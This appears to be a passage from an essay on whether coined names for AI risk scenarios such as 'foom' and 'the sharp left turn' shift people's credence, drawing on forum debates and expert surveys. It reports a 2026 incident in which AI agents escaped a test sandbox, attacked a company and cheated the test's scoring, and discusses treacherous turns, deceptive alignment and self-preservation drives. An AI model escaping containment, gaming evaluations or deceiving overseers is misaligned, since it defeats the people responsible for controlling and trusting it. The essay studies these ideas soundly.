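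Nobody knows what people would have believed if the names had not existed. The closest comparison is nuclear winter, which had no name in 1982 and had one in 1983, but the science also changed between those years. A better test would need two similar dangers with similar evidence, only one of which had received a catchy name. Historians could then compare funding and opinion polls for both. They would have trouble finding the unnamed one, because archives and newspaper databases are much easier to search for "grey goo" than for a description that every writer worded differently.

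## How writers on AI risk use the names

Nobody recorded what people believed about grey goo or foom before they learned the names. But the people who coined, spread and attacked the AI names mostly did so in writing, much of which is still online. Readers can check who has made the critique, whether writers use a name consistently, and whether they write as though the event were certain.

### Who has made the complaint

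Few people have explicitly applied the critique to AI vocabulary. The AI researcher Alex Turner came closest in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), where he warned that "suggestive names" were distorting the thinking of people who worry about AI, himself included, and listed about twenty such names. One was "reward". In trial-and-error training, reward is a number that determines which behaviour the training strengthens. The word sounds like something the system wants, and Turner thinks this makes it too easy to assume that an advanced AI will seek reward.

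He took the idea from an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott advised them to rename the code G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

Turner complained that a name can attach unproven properties to something that exists, as psychoanalysts did with "libido". This differs from the complaint that a name makes people believe in an event that may never happen. Turner did not list "foom", "the treacherous turn" or "the sharp left turn".

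Turner also made a much larger claim, that "subtle word games" account for much of the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that evidence of misleading words is hardly evidence of a bad case. Turner answered that he believed the larger claim but had not meant the essay to support it. His evidence that the words mislead people was his own experience. He would notice a bad word, talk to the person who used it, and find mistakes in their reasoning that matched the word. He counted himself among the people misled, and estimated that such word games had taken about 3,000 hours of his time. These are the impressions of one person who was looking for the problem.

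Another researcher, replying to Turner, did mention the sharp left turn, which he thought people mostly explained through "metaphor and cryptic sayings". He blamed the field's recruiting, in which very junior people explain the arguments to even more junior people and details get lost. This is close to the process that the critique describes. But he found the confusion much less common among senior researchers, while the strongest version of the critique applies to experts too.

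Other writers make broader complaints. In *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (Technology and Society, 2026), Colin Ashruf objects to words such as "intelligent" and "training" because they make a tool sound like a person, and suggests "adaptive statistical pattern engine" as a neutral alternative to "AI". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge discusses "thingification", which is closer to the philosophers' concept, but its subject is people's general habit of naming abstract things. Grba (2026) criticizes speculative thinking across AI research, the AI industry and the study of existential risk. All three could be right even if no named scenario has changed anyone's credence.

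### Five readings of "sharp left turn"

Someone who had read Soares's essay asked on LessWrong for a crisper definition of "sharp left turn", since the term already seemed to be in wide use. The question listed five things that it might cover:

1. An AI's abilities carry over to new situations further than its values do.
2. This happens, or starts to matter, when the AI reaches a certain level of power.
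3. The abilities increase very fast.
4. A treacherous turn follows.
5. The AI switches from seeming aligned to pursuing treachery very fast.

Soares's description includes the first three items, and the other two belong to Bostrom's term. If the first item is always part of the definition and each of the others may or may not be, there are 16 possible definitions. Suppose two people give the first item a probability of 0.4, and give each later item a probability of 0.5 if all the earlier ones hold. One defines the term by the first item alone, so she says that the probability of a sharp left turn is 0.4. The other requires all five, so he says 0.4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.025. They seem to disagree by a factor of 16, but they differ only on what the term means.

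One reply described a researcher who gives "sharp left turn" another meaning, a point at which neural networks start to improve faster as they get bigger, and who thinks that people might be able to predict such points. This meaning concerns measured performance and involves no claim about values. Readers who knew only Soares's meaning could take a report of such a point as confirmation of his forecast.

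These exchanges support the part of claim (a) that people use one name for different things, but not the part that they do so without noticing, because here somebody noticed and asked.

Another forum user adapted the name to propose the "sharp right turn", in which AI systems suddenly start to behave very well because they have understood that looking bad would get them punished. The user noted that people already called this idea "deceptive alignment", and a commenter objected that the new name would make both turns harder to remember. A newcomer who met all these terms separately might mistake one danger for two or three.

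### "If", "when" and "the"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, writing about nanotechnology, described a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which a writer begins with "if this technology arrives, we will face that problem" and soon discusses the problem as though it were coming. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, applied his phrase to the literature on AI and existential risk after reading 81 peer-reviewed papers. They complain that writers who connect dangerous AI with consciousness tend to take it "simply as a given" that machines will become conscious, without giving evidence.

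In one of their examples, which fits the complaint well, an author divides the future into two periods, separated by "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness". The author admits that people disagree about whether machines can be conscious at all, and if they can't, the second period will never start.

A weaker example is the present-tense statement that in an intelligence explosion the creation of a sufficiently capable AI "is followed by an inexorable process" of increasing intelligence. ("Intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is an older term than foom for much the same idea.) People normally use the present tense to explain what a term means, as in "a dragon breathes fire", so the statement need not be a prediction.

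Bareis and colleagues describe tendencies but don't report how many of the 81 papers show each one. They also left out blogs and books, where writers coined the AI names and mostly use them. The quotations below come from outside their sample. Some were picked because the writer left out the "if" and others because the writer kept it, so they show that both kinds of wording exist but not how common either is.

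Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post about a detailed scenario of the next few years, reports that one forecaster's "median for the intelligence explosion shifted from 2027 to 2028". The phrasing makes only the date seem uncertain. A reader would probably take it to mean that he gives an intelligence explosion a 0.5 probability of happening by 2028, but it is unclear whether the median assumes that one will eventually happen. If it does, his probability is below 0.5.

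The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further by titling an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Titles have little room for conditions, and this one includes the hedge "looks like", but anyone who saw only the title would think the event had a date.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mixed factual and conditional wording in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). He wrote that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening" near a sentence that begins "If that happens". He did not expect full automation in 2026. By "takeoff" he apparently meant a trend he could already observe, while other writers use the word for the rapid rise that might come at the end of that trend.

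Four months later, Clark co-wrote a much more careful paper with 21 others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". They judge that the gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed" for one, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They mostly write "could" and "if", and they refer to "an" intelligence explosion where the forecasters wrote "the".

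When writers on AI risk give advice, such as that policymakers should prepare for "an intelligence explosion's impacts", it is harder to see that the event is hypothetical. This wording is no more a mistake than a sign telling people to use the stairs during a fire, which doesn't predict a fire.

Chan and colleagues also say that the prediction depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. New ideas get harder to find over time, which tends to slow progress, but if AI systems do the research, better systems also mean more research. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Estimates of r from past data on three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

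Possible obstacles include a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that last for months. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these mixed and partly indirect. Still, better measurements could show that r is below 1 or that experiments need too much computing power. Either result would lower a reader's credence in the event, whereas psychoanalysts never offered a comparable way to show that their claims about libido were wrong.

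The press shortened the message of Chan and colleagues' paper. Olson's Axios article about it, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), also carries the headline "AI pioneers warn of an 'intelligence explosion'". In the first headline, the "if" is about whether AI begins improving itself. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. They are uncertain whether this will make progress explode.

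None of these texts plainly cites a newly coined name as though it reported a discovery, and one that did would be better evidence for the critique. Chan and colleagues, for example, write that computer scientists have long "theorized" that AI would design its own successors.

Wording is also a poor guide to belief. People say "the Second Coming" and "the Loch Ness Monster" whether or not they expect to see either, and a writer who leaves out the "if" may have a credence of 0.9 or may be avoiding repetition. Readers may infer the missing condition. Even if people who write "when" have higher credences, they may write that way because they were already convinced. A test of whether names encourage writers to drop the condition would compare a random sample of sentences that use the name with a matching sample that describes the same event without it. If 30% of the sentences in both samples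 left out the "if", the name would not explain the omission. Measuring how either kind of sentence affects readers would take an experiment.

### Critics who use the names

Opponents also use a name to identify the argument they reject. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) uses the term throughout to reject Soares's comparison with human evolution. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it and only its genes pass to the next generation, but humans began to pass on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, so even if only one in 10,000 survived in the culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

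Pope argues that human abilities took off because evolution had been throwing away nearly everything that individuals learned. AI developers don't do that, so an AI system has no comparable waste to stop. He compares the worry that AI will take off in the same way to a carmaker's fear that its cars will explode because a rival's did, when the rival had fitted landmines as hubcaps. He accepts that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems do AI research, but he expects that to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

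Pope asks why, without the evolutionary comparison, anyone should "even elevate the very specific claim" that an AI's abilities will suddenly broaden just as every alignment technique fails. The same objection applies to singling out Mortimer Snodgrass as a murder suspect without evidence. Pope could make the objection briefly because his readers knew which claim he meant.

But Pope also writes of "the human sharp left turn" as a past event. If something called a sharp left turn has already happened once, the AI version can sound like a second case of a known kind, which he denies. He also applies the name to only half of what Soares described, the leap in abilities. Everyone agrees that this leap happened in humans, but whether human aims diverged from what evolution favoured is in dispute.

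Steven Byrnes sets out that dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He shares Pope's doubts about the comparison with evolution and offers a different one. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives such as hunger and a dislike of pain, and returns today to find ice cream, video games and birth control. She would certainly be surprised. Soares's side thinks her design failed, and other writers reply that people have not gone extinct and still have children, so she should be fairly pleased. Byrnes says the story can't settle the question because it leaves out exactly what Ev wanted, but he thinks AI developers could be surprised in the same way.

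Byrnes also presents the case that alignment carries over further than abilities do, since knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one, and an AI could learn such preferences long before it had the skill. He thinks optimists and pessimists disagree partly because many optimists picture people checking nearly every step, while pessimists picture an AI that keeps developing new ideas on its own. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

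He is also careful with the name. He calls the event "the so-called 'sharp left turn'" and asks separately how sharp it would be. He bets on something more gradual than a jump within one training run. A reader can therefore share his worry about the left turn and still doubt that it will be sharp.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly uses the plural and distinguishes kinds of growth. The most extreme kind heads towards infinity at a fixed date. Ord argues that this is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because successive rounds of improvement would have to shorten rapidly. If every round took at least a month, at most 12 would fit into a year. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches such a date. The shared name helped both writers show readers which dispute they were joining, and neither treated it as the name of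 one definite event.

### Replacing the name with its description

One test for harmful reification is to replace a name with its full description. Yudkowsky recommended this as a remedy for confused arguments in his 2008 essay "Taboo Your Words", named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Under his rule, two people arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there would stop using the word "sound". One would then say that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other that nobody hears anything, and both would be right.

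"Today's safety methods will stop working at the sharp left turn" is an invented but typical sentence. On the first of the five readings, "the sharp left turn" means the point at which an AI's abilities carry over to many new situations but the good behaviour its training produced does not. The sentence then means that today's safety methods will stop working at the point where an AI becomes able to do many new things and the results of those methods don't carry over. This is true by definition, because the failure of those methods is part of what defines the point.

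The original sentence sounded like a prediction because "the sharp left turn" quietly asserted that the point will come. Written out, that assertion has two parts:

- Somebody will build an AI whose abilities carry over very widely.
- When that happens, the good behaviour that training gave it will not carry over.

A reader can now give each part its own probability and see where people disagree. Pope doubts the second part, because he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through a jump in abilities, and Byrnes thinks it depends on how closely people supervise the AI. Pope's main argument is about whether human evolution gives any reason to expect a sudden jump, which this definition leaves out. If the name had been used instead of the definition, the reader might have argued about whether safety methods would survive the sharp left turn, even though the definition already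 includes their failure.

Replacing a disputed word with a description does not always support the critic. When Turner complained that an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra relied on the word "reward", Greenblatt answered that one could replace it with a phrase for whatever had led training to strengthen a behaviour, and the argument "would stand totally fine". Greenblatt had doubts about Cotra's argument, but they did not depend on the word. He thought, for example, that simple precautions, such as training a second copy of the AI to watch for bad actions, might prevent the failure she described.

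Replacing names is also tiring. One person who replied to Turner tries to keep in mind both his own meaning of a loaded term and the one the speaker probably intends, but finds this almost impossible when tired. When he can't, he asks the speaker for a typical example. That works for "reward", but nobody can yet point to a sharp left turn in an AI system, so the speaker would have to describe one instead.

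## Surveys of AI experts and what they can show about names

In a survey, researchers ask people directly what they believe, which they don't do when they study writers' wording. Several researchers have asked AI experts how worried they are or how probable they think a catastrophe is, and one also asked which of the field's terms the experts knew.

### Who knows the terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people who had published a peer-reviewed paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) replied. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. These percentages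 are consistent with 86 people having given their occupation, which would mean about eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

Field asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as preserving themselves, whatever their main goal is. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract misreports this 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.)

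Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who knew "instrumental convergence" better tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40. Other comparisons showed a similar pattern. Among those who knew the term at least fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

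Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the literature more than from rejecting its premises. That is one of at least four explanations for the correlation:

- The name persuades people. Knowing the term makes the tendency feel like an established fact, as the critique predicts.
- The arguments persuade people. Those who know the term have usually read the reasoning behind it and found it convincing. This is close to Field's view.
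- Worried people learn the terms. They were concerned about AI already, so they read about it and picked up the vocabulary.
- A handful of safety researchers produce the correlation. Their job requires them to know the terms, and people who take that job tend to be worried.

The eight safety researchers could explain most of the correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4, everybody else averaged about 1.1, and the spread of all the scores was 1.35, they would produce a correlation of about −0.2 by themselves, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 78. These familiarity figures are invented, but they fit the percentages Field reports. Anyone with the data could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety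 researchers.

There is also evidence that people can worry about AI risk before they learn its vocabulary. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before it started, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. The two groups differed in other ways too, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample, and they are the people most likely to hear the terms used to discuss it.

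### Evidence against a strong effect in Field's data

In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is roughly what "instrumental convergence" means. Only 37% knew the term even a little, so at least 14% held the belief while barely knowing the term. By the same arithmetic, at least 40% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks while barely knowing the term.

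Safety researchers knew the name best, but their views on self-preservation were close to those of academics. They gave the statement about it an average of 3.71 and academics gave it 3.35, one of the narrowest gaps in the survey. The two groups differed far more on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (1.29 and 2.93). If knowing the name persuaded people of the idea, the gap on self-preservation should have been the widest. The survey included few safety researchers, so their averages are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the name had this effect.

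Field also ran a small experiment. After the first ratings, each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose piece was a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

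Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and a comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss any effect smaller than about d = 0.85. So the texts may have had an ordinary persuasive effect that Field couldn't detect. Still, if several paragraphs of argument barely moved these experts, two words probably wouldn't easily sway them, at least in one sitting. Vividness didn't help with everyone, and one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

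None of this is much evidence about "foom" specifically. "Instrumental convergence" is a dry, technical name for a tendency, and people who know it probably learned it along with an argument, whereas they could have picked up "foom" from a joke.

### How much the wording of a question matters

The largest regular survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. To test the effect of wording, they gave each person one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" but differed in the cause or the time limit.

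| Cause or time limit in the question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause such a disaster, so by the conjunction rule, a disaster caused that way can't be more probable than one caused by AI advances in any way. Yet the people who read about losing control gave slightly higher answers. The difference could be chance (one at least as large would arise about 9% of the time if the wording had no effect), but support theory predicts this pattern when a question describes a specific route that some people would otherwise overlook.

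Everybody also answered a more general question, on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average for "extremely bad" was 9%, against 16% for the first question in the table. Assuming such machines should, if anything, have raised the average. It was probably lower because people had to leave room for four other outcomes. Both medians were 5%, so the format mainly affected people with high estimates.

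Forecasts of dates varied even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, though the occupations question came with a different lead-in. Respondents put the first event 17 years away when asked to name the year in which it would reach a given probability, and 34 years away when asked to give a probability for a given year.

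Grace's *FAQ* about the survey describes an even larger effect, from a study of college graduates by Karger and others. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered normally. Grace knows of no replication and doubts that researchers with quantitative training would show the effect.

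These are effects of descriptions and answer formats. Neither Grace and colleagues nor Field gave two groups the same description and only one of them a name, so their results can't show a label effect. The results do show that any label effect would have to compete with large influences from other parts of the question.

Surveys also show that experts can take a scenario seriously without being given a name for it. Grace and colleagues described an intelligence explosion to some respondents without using the term. These respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, and judged how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance".

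Grace found a similar result among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Presumably few of them had met the phrase "the treacherous turn" often enough for it to feel familiar. Respondents who had thought a lot about the topic gave somewhat higher figures, which fits the critique but fits the other three explanations of Field's correlation equally well.

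### The latest surveys

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, although researchers had answered it in December 2024. The survey received 1,580 usable answers, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates how much researchers' answers changed. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump. Across all three versions of the question, about 47% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. The average answer to the first version rose only from 16% to 18%. A name that moved one researcher in 25 from below 10% to at least 10% could also have doubled the median, so studies of the effect of names should compare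 whole distributions.

The earlier rounds are evidence against a large cumulative effect of the names. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median answer on the argument for an intelligence explosion was also the same in all three years. If familiarity with the names had steadily raised researchers' estimates, some increase should have appeared over those seven years. Something else could have lowered them by the same amount, but nobody has suggested what.

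Portfolio reports a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can give extinction a probability of 10% and still worry more about deepfakes. But it suggests that the named scenarios are not what most researchers think of first.

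The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, surveys a regular panel called LEAP. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the desk tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

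A survey with a looser definition got a very different result. In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already exists. The sample was small and the survey came several months later, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. Still, both surveys used the name "AGI", so anyone who quoted the results without the definitions would make the experts seem to disagree more than they do.

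"Catastrophe" covers an equally wide range of outcomes. In a study with three rounds of anonymous voting in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The article also cites an earlier estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Both figures can be right, because a catastrophe in this sense need not cause extinction. The published study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shortens the risk labels that the experts saw, so its readers get less description of each risk.

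The institute made and corrected a similar mistake. It had asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average expert expected 23% to say so. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then restored the original wording after a forum user objected, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The scenario's short name made the mistake easy to make, because "23% for rapid progress" reads naturally.

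### Real incidents in 2026

Both the AI Impacts and the LEAP answers date from before July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, many people had only written about AI agents doing such things. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to cheat it.

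Opinions seem to have changed afterwards. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* summarises in Greek a Bloomberg analysis, according to which people who predict disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the incidents brought their fears to the wider public.

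If that is accurate, it counts slightly against the critique. "Foom", "the treacherous turn" and "the sharp left turn" were in circulation during the two years when the worriers seemed to be losing. The new factor in July was an event. This is a journalist's impression, though, and journalists have reasons to prefer a story of sudden change.

The incidents also make later surveys much harder to interpret. If researchers' median estimate rises again in the next round, the cause may be the attack on Hugging Face, more capable AI systems, hearing the names more often in the news, or all of these. The attack also increased use of the vocabulary, because people needed words to discuss it. The surveys from before July are therefore a valuable baseline, but even surveying the same people before and after would not separate the effect of the names from the effect of the news.

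A name could also affect what people conclude from an incident. Someone with "the treacherous turn" in mind may count the attack as one, although the agents were trying to beat a test and showed no sign of having behaved well for months while waiting to become strong. An experiment could measure this effect by describing the attack to all participants and mentioning the name to only half.

### The missing experiment

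The experiment the critique needs is simple. Participants read a description of a way that AI could go wrong. Half of them also read its name, in a sentence such as "Researchers call this the quiet handover". The experimenters then split both halves again, so that some people get an argument for expecting the event and others don't. Everybody gives the probability that it will happen. Here are the four groups, with invented averages:

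| | No argument | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 10% | 16% |
| Name | 13% | 17% |

In this example the name adds three points without an argument and one point with one, or two on average, and the argument adds more than the name does. The studies of scientific jargon suggest that the name should matter most when there is no argument, and this design would show whether that is true of credence. It would also separate two of the explanations of Field's correlation, persuasion by the name and persuasion by the argument, which no survey of existing beliefs can do.

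The names should be new and the scenarios unfamiliar to specialists, because an AI safety researcher who reads a plain description of foom will think "foom" whether or not the word is on the page. The experimenters should use many names and scenarios. They should also ask for the total probability of an AI catastrophe, since a name might lead experts to raise their estimate for the quiet handover and lower their estimates for every other disaster, leaving the total unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 surveys used an outcome that would suit this question, an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

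The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.1. Researchers usually want an 80% chance (called 80% *power*) of getting a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. To have that chance, the true difference between two equal groups must be 2.80 times its standard error, which is how far the measured difference typically strays from the true one. (The 2.80 is 1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% power.) With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n) in units of d, so

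n = 2 × 2.80² / d² = 2 × 7.85 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570.

The experiment therefore needs about 3,140 people, half of whom read the name. Splitting each half by whether they also see an argument doesn't raise this total if the aim is to measure the name's average effect. Testing whether the name matters less when there is an argument takes about 12,560 people if the two effects differ by 0.1, as in the table.

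In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses. Its 2024 sample, split in two, could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.14. Members of the public are easier to recruit, and a name should affect them most because they are new to the subject. Asking everyone beforehand for their credence in an AI catastrophe would reduce the number of participants needed. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces the requirement to about 565 people in each half, though the first question might make participants guess what the study is about.

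### How much names could have contributed

Until somebody runs that experiment, an estimate must rest on assumptions. The first is that researchers' credences have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. This fits the 2024 figures, in which the average was 18%, half the researchers gave at least 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%. An effect of d = 0.1 would then be a difference of about two percentage points.

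The second assumption is that names affect credence in an AI catastrophe about as much as they affect concern about the weather. The name "Lucifer" raised the English participants' concern by d = 0.2, or four points. Naming a heat wave in Germany lowered perceived risk by d = 0.28, or nearly six points. That result still needs confirming, so it seems fair to halve it, which gives a range of −3 to +4. This range probably overstates the effect of names in both directions, since the weather studies found no clear effect on the questions closest to credence.

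Repetition gives a second estimate. The corrected size of the illusory truth effect, d = 0.37, would convert to seven points, but each person's score is usually an average over dozens of statements. Such averages vary less from person to person than single answers do, which makes d larger. Converting the ratings themselves is safer. In the experiment by Riesthuis and Woods, one repetition raised belief from about 0.55 to 0.58, which multiplies the odds by about 1.14. The same multiplication raises a credence of 10% to about 11%.

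Field's data give an upper limit on how much names could raise credence. Suppose names caused the whole correlation of −0.23, and the same correlation holds for credence. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" averages about 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 4, roughly one standard deviation above "Never heard of it". If credence has a standard deviation of 20 points, familiarity would add about 0.23 × 20, or four to five points, for the average respondent and about 14 for someone who knows the term well. Some of the correlation surely comes from arguments, earlier worry and the eight safety researchers. If names account for a quarter of it, which is a guess, the figures fall to about one point and three to four points.

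Names have therefore plausibly shifted the average AI researcher's estimate by between −3 and +4 percentage points, with a best guess of about +1. Without names, the December 2024 average of 18% would have been between 14% and 21%, and most likely about 17%. This leaves out a less direct effect, which is that a catchy name can help an argument reach people who would not otherwise have heard it. Their change of mind is warranted if the argument is good, and otherwise the argument is as much to blame as the name.

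The range depends most on the assumption that the effect of a name levels off. Some specialists have much higher credences. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, Smartmania reports. Moving from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine. If every encounter with a name multiplied the odds by 1.14, as the first repetition did in the experiment, 17 encounters would be enough to move someone from 10% to 50%, and a specialist may have that many in a week. The range is narrow because each repetition adds less in the laboratory, but that pattern may not hold for specialists, who have been hearing "foom" since 2008.
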